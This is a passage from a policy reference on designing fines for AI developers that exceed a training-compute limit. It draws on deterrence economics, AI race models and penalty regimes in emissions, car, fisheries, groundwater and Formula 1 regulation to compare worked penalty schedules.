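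Shavell also discusses extending liability to related parties. This helps if they have assets of their own and some control over the offender. A parent company or majority shareholder would often meet both conditions, but a small investor wouldn't.

Deposits are the best of these remedies for a compute limit because they make the fine collectable and don't require anyone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Personal liability would be a useful addition for deliberate breaches, but neither remedy makes a breach easier to detect.

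### A price or a sanction

A developer may treat even a large fine as just another cost of training. In 1984, the legal scholar Robert Cooter drew a relevant distinction between prices and sanctions. A price is what someone pays for doing something the law permits, while a sanction is a punishment for doing what it forbids. People facing a price adjust their behaviour gradually as the price changes. A sanction takes effect all at once when someone crosses the legal line, so most people stay on the right side of it, and moderate changes in its size make little difference to what they do.

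Cooter advised officials to use prices when they can measure the harm from an activity but don't know how much of the activity is desirable, and sanctions when they know what people should do but can't easily measure the harm from disobedience. A compute limit is closer to the second case, if the limit is set at roughly the right level. The fine for exceeding it, even slightly, should then be clearly larger than the gain.

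The best-known evidence that a small fine can backfire comes from Israeli day-care centres. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted how many parents arrived late to collect their children at ten private centres in Haifa over 20 weeks. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels per child, then about $2.70, for a delay of ten minutes or more. The other four centres were the control group. The six centres withdrew the fine at the start of week 17. The table averages the study's figures for each group.

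| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | With the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled where parents were fined, and it stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini's preferred explanation is that parents had not known what would happen if they were often late. The centre might have done something serious, such as refusing to keep the child. Once it introduced a fine, parents learned that the worst consequence was a small payment, less than a babysitter charged for an hour, and they still knew this after the fine ended. Another common explanation is that parents felt less guilty once they were paying.

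The experiment was small, and Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that every fine has this effect. They think a very large fine would probably stop all parents from coming late. Later survey experiments asked people to imagine the same situation and found that a fine would make them less late, though people don't always behave as they predict in surveys.

AI companies already calculate what a breach would cost, so guilt probably matters less to them than it did to the parents. The explanation based on information could still apply. A company that exceeds a new limit today might fear a public backlash, the loss of government contracts or a forced shutdown. If the law made a $1 million fine the only consequence, the company might be less afraid to exceed the limit. A law could reduce this risk by stating that paying the fine doesn't make the run lawful, and by letting the regulator order further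 measures.

A market for pollution permits is a closer comparison to a compute limit than a day-care centre is, because firms decide how far to exceed a quantity. Each firm can buy permits to cover its emissions, or emit without them and risk an audit and a fine. Emitting one more unit without a permit saves the firm the price of that permit, so it should pay only if the price is higher than the expected fine for that unit. The firm's own cost of cutting emissions shouldn't affect this choice, because every firm can buy permits at the same price.

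In theory, tougher enforcement should reduce violations, and how much a firm violates should depend little on its costs or on whether it buys or sells permits. But tougher enforcement should also increase demand for permits. If the supply is fixed, this would raise the price of permits and therefore the gain from cheating, which would offset part of the reduction in violations.

If developers could trade compute allowances, the regulator could use the market price as a direct estimate of what a little more compute is worth to them, and a single fine per unit could deter all of them from small excesses. Without trading, the gain from extra compute may differ greatly between companies, and each has a reason to understate its own.

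### What a race changes

The gain from a breach can also depend on what rivals do. Suppose the most advanced developer wins a prize of $4 billion, and developers that tie for first place share it equally. With two developers, a breach gains $2 billion whether or not the rival complies. If the rival complies, the developer's winnings rise from $2 billion to $4 billion, and if the rival breaches, they rise from zero to $2 billion. With five developers, the first to breach gains $3.2 billion, because its winnings rise from $800 million to $4 billion. The last to breach gains only $800 million, because it goes from winning nothing to sharing the prize with four others.

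In this simple contest, a fine that stops the first breach will stop all the others. Real companies may have more to lose. If a developer that fell behind also lost $3 billion of existing business, the last breach would be worth $3.8 billion, and a fine that deters breaches while everyone complies could fail after the first breach. A company may also comply only if it trusts that the fine will stop its rivals.

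*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han et al., 2020) models sanctions in a race to develop AI. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that do well spread through a population of players. Developers must complete a number of steps to win, and in each round they can work safely or unsafely. Unsafe work is faster, but it may cause a disaster, in which case the developer loses its winnings.

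A simplified calculation shows how this creates a dilemma. Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the prize is much larger than anything earned along the way, and winning sooner is worth proportionally more. Two developers who both work unsafely then do better than two who both work safely only if the risk of disaster is below about 33 per cent. But a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to work safely or unsafely will prefer unsafe work until the risk reaches about 78 per cent. Between those two figures, each developer has a reason to work unsafely even though both would be better off if both worked safely.

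In this model, punishment slows an unsafe developer down instead of fining it. According to the summary in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), punishing all unsafe work reduces it in the dilemma region, but also discourages fast work where the risk is low and the speed is worth having. A later version of the model punishes unsafe work only by developers that had voluntarily committed to work safely. This still reduces unsafe work considerably in the dilemma region, without over-regulating where the risk is low.

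These results give some support to sanctions that slow an offender down and to agreements that companies join voluntarily, but they can't show how large a fine should be. In the model, a disaster also harms mainly the developer that causes it, so developers become careful without penalties when the risk is high enough. If most of the harm would fall on other people, developers would lose this reason to be careful, and penalties would be needed at high risk too. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this research, adds that existing models largely assume a winner-takes-all race, although several advanced AI systems might coexist. In that case, a lead would be worth less and a smaller fine would be enough.

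Recent experiments have put people into such a race. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which compares human players with AI language models, safe work advances a company by 1 step a round and unsafe work by 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. A company that always works unsafely would finish about 4.5 steps ahead of one that never does, but each unsafe choice adds to the risk that it loses everything it has earned.

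The human participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) responded to their opponent's last move and to their own position in the race. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe work. The experiment was a game with small stakes, but it suggests that a fine set to deter the leader could be too low to deter a company trying to catch up.

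A regulator would also have to estimate how long a lead the extra compute gives and how much each month of that lead is worth. The best evidence on lead times comes from comparing American and Chinese developers. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The article would add two months, because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that a 16-fold advantage in compute should give a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese companies recover about half of this through distillation (training their own models on the outputs of American ones).

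In the running example, IFP's figures imply that 30 per cent more compute gives a lead of about 1.2 months, or 0.6 months if rivals can recover half of it. The fourfold yearly growth in training compute suggests a longer lead of about 2.3 months. If a month's lead is worth $1 billion, which is again only an assumption, the gain is between $600 million and $2.3 billion. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $1.2 billion for the lowest estimate of the gain and $4.6 billion for the highest.

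The value of a month is even less certain than the number of months. It might be close to zero if customers rarely switch providers, or very large if the better model speeds up the company's own research. A fine based on a low estimate may not deter the breach at all, but a fine that is too high does little damage as long as developers can tell in advance whether a run will exceed the limit.

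## How do other fields charge for exceeding a quantity limit?

For decades, regulators have charged companies for each tonne, gram or kilogram above a limit, so there is some evidence about which charges work. European and American power companies almost always stay within their emission limits, but several carmakers in the United States paid fuel-economy fines year after year until Congress set the fines to zero in 2025.

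### Power-plant emissions

The EU Emissions Trading System covers power stations, factories, airlines and ships. A company must surrender one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emitted in the previous year, and it can buy more allowances if it has too few. Article 16 of the system's founding directive, as consolidated by the European Union (2024), requires a company that surrenders too few by 30 September to pay 100 euros for each tonne not covered. For allowances issued since 2013, this penalty rises with consumer prices. The company must also surrender the missing allowances the following year.

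This last duty makes the fine much more effective. If an allowance costs 80 euros, a company that breaches the rule pays the 100-euro fine and still has to buy the allowance a year later, so it gains only a year's interest on 80 euros. If the price rose to 150 euros and the fine were the only consequence, the company would save 50 euros a tonne by paying the fine instead of buying allowances. Because it still owes the allowance, a breach costs about 100 euros more than compliance at either price, so the regulator doesn't need to predict allowance prices.

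The European Commission (2025) reports that operators responsible for over 99 per cent of power, industry and aviation emissions in the EU carbon market met their obligations on time in the 2024 cycle. Nine countries fined 31 installations for surrendering too few allowances, and six countries penalised 11 aircraft operators. Authorities found 47 breaches of emissions duties by installations and imposed 36 penalties totalling 476.5 million euros, an average of about 13 million each. Shipping companies joined the market that year and surrendered more than 99 per cent of the allowances they owed, according to MLex's *EU carbon market drives sharp fall in power-sector emissions, report says* (2025).

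Most companies calculate their emissions, mainly from the fuel they burn. Only 274 installations, or 3.2 per cent, measure any emissions continuously. But each company needs an approved monitoring plan, and an accredited outside verifier checks its yearly report. If a report is missing or unreliable, the authority makes a conservative estimate, as authorities did for 62 installations in 2024, so a company can't avoid the fine by failing to report.

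Officials have little discretion over the fine. In Billerud, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2013) upheld it even for a company that had enough allowances but surrendered them late. Governments must also publish offenders' names, and they can bar a shipping company from EU ports if it fails to surrender its allowances for two or more periods in a row. For the first three years, from 2005, the fine was lower, at 40 euros a tonne (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2015).

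The US Acid Rain Program is older and very similar. It limits sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from power plants. Under *42 USC 7651j*, a plant owes a fine of $2,000 for each excess ton "without demand", which means the fine is due as soon as the plant exceeds the limit and no official has to bring a case. For sulphur dioxide, which the programme controls with tradable allowances, the Environmental Protection Agency must also deduct the excess from the plant's later allowances.

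The EPA adjusts the $2,000 fine for inflation each year. By 2025 it had reached about $5,053 a ton, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Hikes Fines for Polluting Power Plants* (2025), a summary of the agency's notice. For most of the programme's first decade, a sulphur dioxide allowance cost less than $300, so the fine was roughly ten or more times the price of an allowance. Plants also had to install monitors that measure emissions continuously, which left little room to dispute how much they had emitted. The EPA has reported almost complete compliance since the programme began in 1995.

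Neither record proves that the fines caused the compliance, because allowances were usually easy to buy and many European companies received theirs free in the early years. But the fines made buying allowances cheaper than exceeding the limit.

### Rates that rise with the excess

**Cars.** The EU sets each carmaker a target for the average carbon dioxide emissions of its new cars, in grams per kilometre. A carmaker that misses the target pays a premium for each gram of excess, multiplied by the number of new cars it registered that year. Through 2018 the rate was 5 euros for the first gram, 15 for the second, 25 for the third and 95 for each one after that. Since 2019 the rate has been 95 euros for every gram, under Article 8 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2019). The table shows how much the premium changed.

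| Excess over the target | Premium per car until 2018 | Premium per car since 2019 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gram | €5 | €95 | 19-fold |
| 2 grams | €20 | €190 | 9.5-fold |
| 3 grams | €45 | €285 | 6.3-fold |
| 4 grams | €140 | €380 | 2.7-fold |
| 10 grams | €710 | €950 | 1.3-fold |

The old schedule set low penalties for small misses. This made some sense, because a carmaker can't fully control which of its models customers buy. But a company could plan to exceed its target by a gram for 5 euros a car. The single rate removed that option. Volkswagen announced in January 2021 that it had missed its 2020 target by about half a gram and expected to pay more than 100 million euros. At the old rate, the same miss would have cost roughly 6 million.

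Carmakers still get some allowance for doubtful data. When a carmaker can't verify some of its registrations, the European Commission calculates the carmaker's distance from its target with and without those cars. It treats the difference as an error margin and always applies it in the carmaker's favour. The carmaker pays the premium only if it is still above its target after this adjustment.

The EU relaxed the system in 2025, the year a stricter target took effect. The head of Renault had warned that the industry might face penalties of about 15 billion euros. An amendment that June left the rate at 95 euros but let carmakers average their emissions over 2025 to 2027, so they can offset a poor first year with two better ones. No carmaker will pay for an excess in 2025 until after 2027, if at all. The premium had probably become large enough to change what carmakers did, and its size also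 gave them a strong reason to lobby against it.

A commercial fisher in New Zealand needs annual catch entitlement, a tradable right to land a given weight of one fish stock. A fisher who catches more must either buy extra entitlement or pay a charge per kilogram, called a deemed value. According to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Current Deemed value rates*, this charge is higher than the cost of buying entitlement.

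Fisheries New Zealand (2021), the government's fisheries agency, describes three rates for catch above a fisher's entitlement. The interim rate applies during the fishing year, and fishers get the money back if they obtain entitlement later. The annual rate applies to any excess left at the end of the year. Differential rates raise the charge for larger excesses. In the agency's standard schedule, the charge starts to rise once the catch is 20 per cent above the entitlement, and it reaches double the annual rate when the catch is more than twice the entitlement.

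The agency deliberately starts with a mild charge because a boat that sets out for one species often catches another, and it wants fishers to have a way of dealing with accidental catches. A fisher who faced a ruinous charge could throw the extra fish overboard uncounted. The same problem could arise with compute, so a developer that exceeds a limit by accident should find it cheaper to report the excess than to hide it.

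Officials have had to keep changing the rates. The interim rate was once normally half the annual rate, according to Fisheries New Zealand, but the agency later accepted a working group's recommendation to raise it to 90 per cent. Under a ministerial decision published by the fishing group option4, overfishing of a stock should generally lead to a higher rate the following year. The agency was still reviewing individual stocks in 2018 and 2021, and Fisheries New Zealand (2023) proposed changes for three more. The system doesn't prevent all overfishing, but officials can raise a rate that proves too low without new legislation.

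**Fish quotas between EU states.** When an EU member state's boats exceed its quota for a stock, the Commission deducts the excess from a later quota. This is payback in kind, and no money changes hands. (The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a similar rule, with a fixed factor of 1.3.) The Commission multiplies the excess by a factor that depends on how large it was relative to the quota. Article 105 of the EU's 2009 fisheries control regulation set these factors:

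| Overfishing relative to the quota | Factor | Deduction at the top of the band, for a quota of 10,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 1.0 | 500 tonnes |
| 5–10% | 1.1 | 1,100 tonnes |
| 10–20% | 1.2 | 2,400 tonnes |
| 20–40% | 1.4 | 5,600 tonnes |
| 40–50% | 1.8 | 9,000 tonnes |
| Over 50% | 2.0 | No upper limit |

At a factor of 1.0, the state in effect borrows from next year's quota without penalty. The higher factors do penalise it, but each applies to the whole excess rather than only the part in its band, so the deduction jumps at each boundary. With a quota of 10,000 tonnes, a state that overfishes by 4,000 tonnes loses 5,600. Catching one more tonne raises the deduction to about 7,202, an increase of some 1,600. A state just below a boundary therefore has a strong reason to under-report. The pre-2019 car premium avoided this problem because each higher rate applied only to the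 grams in its own band.

A European Commission regulation makes two further adjustments. Any excess of 100 tonnes or less has a factor of 1.0, whatever its percentage, and a state that overfished the same stock three years in a row faces an additional factor of 1.5. The additional factor can also apply to vulnerable stocks. For example, the Commission applied it when Spain exceeded its 2012 quota for Norway lobster, a stock under a multi-year management plan. Spain asked to spread the deduction over three years, and the Commission agreed because a sudden loss of quota would have led boats to discard too many of the lobsters they caught.

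Overfishing has not stopped, and the European Commission still has to deduct from states' quotas every year. Sometimes a state's quota is too small to cover the deduction. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2407* (2024) carried forward deductions from 2023 that were larger than the quotas available. In an earlier round, the Commission found that Denmark, Spain, Estonia, France and the Netherlands had no quota for some of the stocks they had overfished. In such cases the Commission can deduct from the state's quota for another stock in the same area or of the same commercial value. A start-up that couldn't pay a fine would present much the same difficulty, as would a developer that exceeded a compute limit and planned no further large runs.

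### Groundwater in California

Water is closer to compute in one respect, because it is an input. The regulator limits how much a farm pumps, whatever the farm grows with it. A 2014 California law created local agencies that can set such limits, and section 10732 of the California Water Code allows a fine of up to $500 for each acre-foot (about 1.2 million litres) pumped over the limit. The fine is added to any ordinary pumping fee.

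The maximum fine is $500 an acre-foot, so someone who exceeds an allowance by 100 acre-feet can be fined up to $50,000. Whether the fine deters anyone depends on the price of water. During the drought of 2021 and 2022, some buyers in California paid more than $1,000 an acre-foot. A farmer could have pumped too much, paid the maximum fine and still spent less than by buying water, and the local agency couldn't have raised the fine any further. Many agencies set their first pumping allowances only in the 2020s, so it is too early to tell how well the fine works.

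California's *Water Code section 10725.8* lets a groundwater agency require meters on wells, at the owner's expense, and have them calibrated on a reasonable schedule. *Water Code section 10731* lets an agency that is investigating how much water to charge for assume any amount up to the most the well could have pumped. If the well has a permanent meter, however, the agency must presume that the reading is accurate unless its investigation shows otherwise. An honest owner therefore has a good reason to install a meter. A compute regulator could similarly assume that all of a developer's chips ran at full speed unless the developer had reliable records.

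Farms in Madera County depend heavily on wells. Slides from the county's groundwater agency (Madera County GSA, 2022) suggest that it could at first tolerate small excesses, based on studies of how precise the measurements are, and change the penalties later if pumping didn't fall enough.

### Formula 1's limit on computation

Formula 1 already limits computation. Teams design their cars partly by simulating how air flows around them (computational fluid dynamics) and partly by testing scale models in wind tunnels. The sport's governing body, the FIA, restricts both to save money and keep the racing close.

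The rules in force in 2022 measured simulation by multiplying the number of processor cores a team used by their peak clock speed in gigahertz and the hours the simulation ran. The basic allowance was 6 million of these units for each testing period of about two months. A team that ran 1,000 cores at 3 gigahertz for 10 hours would use 30,000 units, or 0.5 per cent of the allowance. The champions received 70 per cent of the basic allowance, and each subsequent team received 5 percentage points more than the one above it, so the tenth team received 115 per cent.

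This unit measures how much processing capacity a team occupied and for how long. It doesn't count how many operations a core completes in each clock cycle, so teams benefit from chips that do a lot per cycle. An earlier version of the rule counted floating-point operations using each chip's rated peak, so teams benefited from chips that had a low rating but still ran their software well. Anyone setting a compute limit in FLOP would also have to choose between counting rated and actual operations.

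No team is known to have exceeded the computing limit, but the FIA has cut a team's computing allowance as punishment for overspending. Formula 1 caps what each team can spend in a year, and the 2021 cap was about $145 million. The FIA's Cost Cap Administration audits the teams and investigates suspected breaches. It found that Red Bull, whose driver Max Verstappen had won that year's championship, had overspent.

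Red Bull overspent by £1.864 million, about 1.6 per cent of the cap. The FIA treats overspends of less than 5 per cent as minor. The Independent's Jackson reports that the overspend would have been £432,652 if the team had applied a tax credit correctly. According to Sports Illustrated (2022), auditors adjusted 13 areas of the team's accounts, including sick pay, catering and the value of unused parts, and the FIA found no evidence of bad faith.

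In October 2022 Red Bull accepted a settlement, which Autosport's *Full FIA report on Red Bull F1 cost cap breach and penalty* reprints. It paid $7 million and lost 10 per cent of its wind-tunnel and simulation allowance for 12 months. The fine was a little over three times the overspend, or 14 times the overspend after the tax credit is included. Motor Sport explains that the fine didn't count towards the cost cap, so Red Bull didn't have to spend less on its car to pay it. The settlement also ruled out deducting championship points, and Verstappen kept his title.

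For a rich team, losing testing time may have been worse than losing $7 million. As the reigning champions, Red Bull already had the smallest allowance, and the penalty cut it from 70 to 63 per cent of the basic amount. The team still won 21 of the 22 races in 2023, but much of that season's car already existed when the cut began, so the results don't show that the cut was harmless. The FIA later found that all ten teams had kept within the cost cap in 2022 and 2023.

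An AI regulator could copy this penalty by reducing an offender's compute allowance for its next training run. This would slow the developer down, as sanctions do in the models of AI races, and the developer couldn't pay to avoid it. But the size of Red Bull's penalty was negotiated, unlike that of the EU's fisheries deductions, so another team couldn't have worked out in advance what penalty the same overspend would bring.

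### American fuel-economy fines

Since the 1970s, US law has required carmakers to meet an average fuel economy across the vehicles they sell. A carmaker that missed the standard paid a fine per vehicle for each tenth of a mile per gallon it fell short. The rate was $5 in the original law and had risen only to $5.50 four decades later. It reached $17 in 2024, according to the law firm Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties for Passenger Cars*.

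At $17 per tenth of a mile per gallon, a company whose vehicles fell one mile per gallon short of the fuel-economy standard owed $170 per vehicle. Raising the price of a $40,000 pickup truck by less than half a per cent would cover that. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*, some carmakers chose to pay because less efficient vehicles had ample profit margins. The government raised the rate for this reason.

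Carmakers paid more than $1.1 billion in US fuel economy fines for model years 2011 to 2020. According to Just Auto, Stellantis, the parent of Chrysler, paid about $400 million for 2016 to 2019, and General Motors paid $128.2 million for 2016 and 2017. Stellantis paid another $190.7 million in 2024 for 2019 and 2020, according to Reuters' *US tells automakers they face no fuel economy penalties* (2025). The companies were effectively paying to sell vehicles they found profitable.

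In July 2025 Congress set the fine to zero in a tax and budget law. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Announces the Reset of Corporate Average Fuel Economy* (2025) presented this as protecting American carmakers from significant fines. Regulators then told the companies that they would owe nothing for any shortfall since the 2022 model year, because the government had not yet collected those fines. A company that had spent money to meet the standards in those years was therefore worse off than one that had ignored them. Slow collection reduced the fine's present value and also gave carmakers time to get the law changed.

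### Why some limits held

The next table compares the systems on the features most likely to explain their records.

| System | Charge compared with the cost of complying | How the charge takes effect | Measurement | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU emissions trading | €100 more, as the allowance is still owed | Fixed by law | Calculated and independently verified | Over 99% of emissions covered on time |
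| US Acid Rain Program | Roughly ten times as much or more in most early years | Owed without demand | Continuous monitors | Almost complete compliance |
| EU car premium | High since 2019 | Formula, after yearly checks | Registrations and tested emissions | Some misses, then relaxed in 2025 |
| New Zealand fish | Set above the price of entitlement | Charged during and after the year | Landed weight | Some overfishing, rates often revised |
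| EU fish quotas | Equal for small excesses, then up to double | Formula, applied by the Commission | Catches reported by states | Overfishing continues |
| California groundwater | At most $500, which can be below the price of water | Local agency must act | Meters in some places | Too early to judge |
| Formula 1 cost cap | Negotiated after the breach | Settlement | Audited accounts | One overspend, then two clean years |
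| US fuel economy | Below the profit on less efficient vehicles | Formula, collected years later | Tested fuel economy and sales | Routine payment, then zero |

Whether companies stay within a limit seems to depend most on how the charge compares with the cost of complying. Carmakers' fuel economy was well measured and their fines followed a formula, but several exceeded the limit anyway because paying was cheaper than complying. In the two emissions markets, paying was clearly the worse choice. A fine can therefore be too low even when it raises a large total. Carmakers paid $1.1 billion over ten model years, more than twice the total that European installations were fined in the 2024 cycle.

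Automatic charges help a regulator apply a high rate consistently. Nobody has to decide to fine a power plant under the Acid Rain Program, so the plant can't gain by lobbying the official in charge. EU finance ministers do have to decide whether to fine governments for excessive budget deficits, and they have never collected such a fine. But a legislature can still change the rules for an automatic charge. The EU and the United States both did so for cars, and the companies furthest from compliance gained the most.

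All of this requires good but not perfect measurement. European factories mostly calculate their emissions rather than measure them directly, and the system works because outsiders verify the figures and authorities fill gaps with conservative estimates. Fish catches are harder to measure because a crew can discard the excess before anyone weighs it.

These are only eight systems, and they differ in too many ways for anyone to separate the effect of one feature from another. In the two with the best records, a power company about to exceed its limit can also buy allowances from someone else, so a high fine rarely forces it to shut anything down. A compute limit may not offer that option. Carmakers can pool their emissions or buy credits, but when a new standard is hard for most of them to meet, few credits are for sale and they all have a reason to lobby against the fine. AI developers under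 a hard limit with no trading would have even fewer options. If the limit stopped all the leading companies from training the models they wanted, they would all want the fine reduced, and a legislature that had set it high enough to deter them would have to expect that pressure.

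## What would a penalty schedule for excess training compute look like?

A penalty schedule is a published rule that sets the base fine for each amount of excess, before the regulator considers intent or other circumstances. A developer that knows the schedule decides whether to exceed the limit by comparing the total fine with the total gain. It decides how far to go by comparing the marginal rate, which is the extra fine for one more unit of excess, with what that unit would earn. A schedule can therefore discourage most breaches but still give a developer that has crossed the limit no reason to stop.

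### Four shapes

In the running example, each percentage point over the limit is 10^25 FLOP of training compute, which costs the developer $10 million. The four schedules below are examples made for this reference, not anyone's proposal. Each sets a fine of $1.5 billion for the example's 30 per cent excess.

- A fixed sum of $1.5 billion for any excess. American state laws also use fixed sums. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a new bill, RAISE Act 2.0, that would charge them by the day, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.
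- A constant rate of $50 million a point, or five times the cost of the compute. The EU carbon market's fine per tonne has this shape.
- Rates that rise in bands, like the EU's old premium on cars. The developer pays $10 million a point for the first 5 points, $30 million for each of the next 15, and $100 million for each point after that.
- A jump of $900 million as soon as the developer crosses the limit, followed by $20 million a point. SB 1047's formula would have this shape if a law applied it to a compute limit.

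To compare them, one also has to assume how the gain grows with the excess. Suppose every 1 per cent increase in training compute is worth about the same to the developer. If x is the excess as a fraction of the limit, the gain is

K × ln(1 + x) − x × $1 billion

where ln is the natural logarithm and the last term is the cost of the extra compute. With K at $8.77 billion, a 30 per cent excess gains $2 billion, as in the running example. The table gives all amounts in millions of dollars.

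| Excess | Gain | Fixed sum | Constant rate | Rising bands | Jump, then constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77 | 1,500 | 50 | 10 | 920 |
| 5% | 378 | 1,500 | 250 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 1,398 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,300 |
| 30% | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 50% | 3,055 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 3,500 | 1,900 |
| Most profitable excess | | about 780% | 46% | 20% | about 190% |

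The last row assumes that the developer is certain to pay. None of the schedules deters it from exceeding the limit, but the size of the breach varies enormously. Under the fixed sum, the developer would keep adding compute until the extra was no longer worth its market price, at almost nine times the limit. The gain formula is not reliable that far above the limit, but the direction is right. Under the rising bands, the developer would stop at 20 per cent over the limit, because the next percentage point would cost $100 million in fines and earn only $63 million.

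Economists call this effect marginal deterrence. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example of a thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 and so might as well steal $5,000. He concludes that expected penalties should rise with expected gains, so that a larger offence never brings a larger net profit. The economics blog Freakonomics traces the idea to the Italian criminologist Cesare Beccaria in the 1700s and to Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516).

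The fixed sum and the jump are better at deterring small breaches. A developer that wants only 5 per cent more compute would gain $378 million, so it would comply with the limit under either of them and breach it under the other two. But both are very harsh on accidents. A developer that accidentally exceeded the limit by 1 per cent would owe at least $920 million. Because compute is such a crude proxy for danger, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) advises against using a compute threshold to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. That objection is stronger when nearly the whole fine depends on whether a run exceeds the limit.

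The chance of detection also affects how steep a schedule is in practice. Stigler expects the authorities to pursue large offences more tenaciously. If a regulator would catch a quarter of small excesses and half of large ones, a constant rate would make the expected fine per unit of excess twice as high for the large ones. Repetition has the opposite effect, because each offence adds another chance of being caught. If each offence has a probability p of detection, the chance of at least one detection in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so a developer with a 50 per cent chance of detection per run would have a 75 per cent chance over two. Stigler argues that this creates a strong incentive to commit a few large offences instead of many small ones, which makes it more important for the fine to keep rising with the size of the excess.

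### Testing the banded schedule

The banded schedule in the table is worth working through, because it looks like a sensible compromise. Its rates are 1, 3 and 10 times the market cost of the excess, and beyond 50 per cent the regulator would order the developer to stop. For the 30 per cent excess, the base fine is:

- 5 points at $10 million, or $50 million
- 15 points at $30 million, or $450 million
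- 10 points at $100 million, or $1 billion

The total is $1.5 billion. Each rate applies only to the points in its own band, so the fine, unlike the EU's deductions for overfishing, doesn't jump at the boundaries. The overall penalty still jumps at 50 per cent because the stop order begins there, which would give a developer a strong reason to report 49 per cent.

The fine is too low. It would have to exceed $2 billion if detection were certain and $4 billion if the chance of detection were 50 per cent. Tripling all the rates would raise the fine for the 30 per cent excess to $4.5 billion, but the developer could then choose a 20 per cent excess instead. That would gain it $1.4 billion against an expected fine of $750 million, leaving it about $650 million ahead. Because a schedule can deter one size of excess but not another, a regulator has to check it at every size.

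Under this gain formula, the first percentage point over the limit is worth the most, about $78 million after the cost of the compute. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, a constant penalty rate therefore has to be about $155 million a point, nearly 16 times the market cost, to deter every excess. The multiple depends heavily on the assumed gain. A multiple of 5 would be enough if the 30 per cent excess were worth $600 million, the lowest of the earlier estimates based on lead times, but it would have to be 18 if the excess were worth $2.3 billion, the highest.

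A regulator that wanted to spare honest mistakes could charge only the market cost of the compute for the first percentage point over the limit and 16 times that cost for each further point. The fine would be $10 million for a 1 per cent excess and $4.65 billion for 30 per cent. A developer could deliberately exceed the limit by one point, but its expected profit would be only about $72 million. A fixed fine of $1.2 billion plus $100 million a point would deter every excess, but it would charge $1.3 billion for a 1 per cent mistake. The cheap band should be no wider than the error a careful developer might make. In the original schedule, the two lower bands are wide enough to make a 20 per cent breach attractive.

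A low ceiling on fines can undo the effect of a rising schedule, because every breach large enough to reach the ceiling carries the same fine. For the example developer, the EU's maximum of 3 per cent of turnover is $1.5 billion, which the original schedule reaches at 30 per cent excess compute. With the fine fixed beyond that point, the developer's best choice would move from 20 per cent to just under 50 per cent, where the stop order begins. The version with 16 times the cost would reach the same ceiling at a little over 10 per cent.

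Rising rates also reward a developer for splitting its training into several runs. Under the original schedule, one run 30 per cent over the limit costs $1.5 billion, whereas two runs that are each 15 per cent over cost $350 million apiece. Splitting would be most useful if the developer could start training a model in one run and continue in another. Sammet and Wale, who designed a tax on large training runs for an AI governance hackathon, give this incentive as a reason to prefer a linear charge, which comes to the same total however the developer divides the training. They would also count the data from all earlier training of the same model, and a banded schedule would need a similar rule. One reader suggested that a company could train the components of a model separately and combine them afterwards. Sammet and Wale replied that a model probably has to be large during training to learn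 highly complex functions, but they cited no evidence.

### Whether diminishing returns justify rising rates

We assume a logarithmic gain because researchers know that each further improvement in model performance takes proportionally more compute. Under this assumption, the value of another point falls from about $78 million at the limit to $48 million at 50 per cent over it. A constant penalty rate that deters the first point will therefore deter all the others. Deterrence alone doesn't require rising rates, and the rate could even fall a little.

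The assumption of diminishing returns may be wrong, because revenue doesn't have to rise in proportion to performance. If each doubling of compute also doubled what customers would pay for a model, returns would be proportional to compute and wouldn't diminish. If a somewhat better model won most of the market, or greatly sped up the company's own research, the last few points of performance could be worth more than the first. A constant penalty rate could then deter small breaches but not large ones, so rising rates would be useful. A regulator can't easily tell in advance which case it faces.

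Rising rates could also be justified if harm grows faster than the excess compute. Stigler thinks the harm from theft grows faster than the sum stolen, but his argument relies on money being worth more to people who have less of it, which has no parallel in training compute. A commenter on Sammet and Wale's proposal notes that AI differs from pollution. A thousand motorists do roughly a thousand times the harm of one, whereas most of the danger from a more advanced AI model may come from the first company to build it, with later companies that build something similar adding less. The commenter would base the levy on how far a model exceeds some fraction of the current state of the art, or would replace the tax with a requirement to get permission from an international body.

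A compute limit near the frontier already does part of what this commenter wants, because it doesn't restrict weaker models. But a schedule that charges ten followers the same as one pioneer is probably too lenient on the pioneer. The best argument for rising rates is a more modest one, that low rates at the bottom of the schedule protect developers from ruinous fines for small errors.

### What to multiply

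The schedules above use the market cost of the excess compute as their base. Turnover or the developer's estimated gain would also be possible.

A fine based on turnover would scale with the size of the company. A rate of 0.1 per cent of turnover per point would give the same $1.5 billion fine in the running example. But, like the maximum under Article 101, it would charge a heavily funded start-up very little and a conglomerate a great deal for an identical breach, whereas a fine based on the cost of the excess compute would treat them alike.

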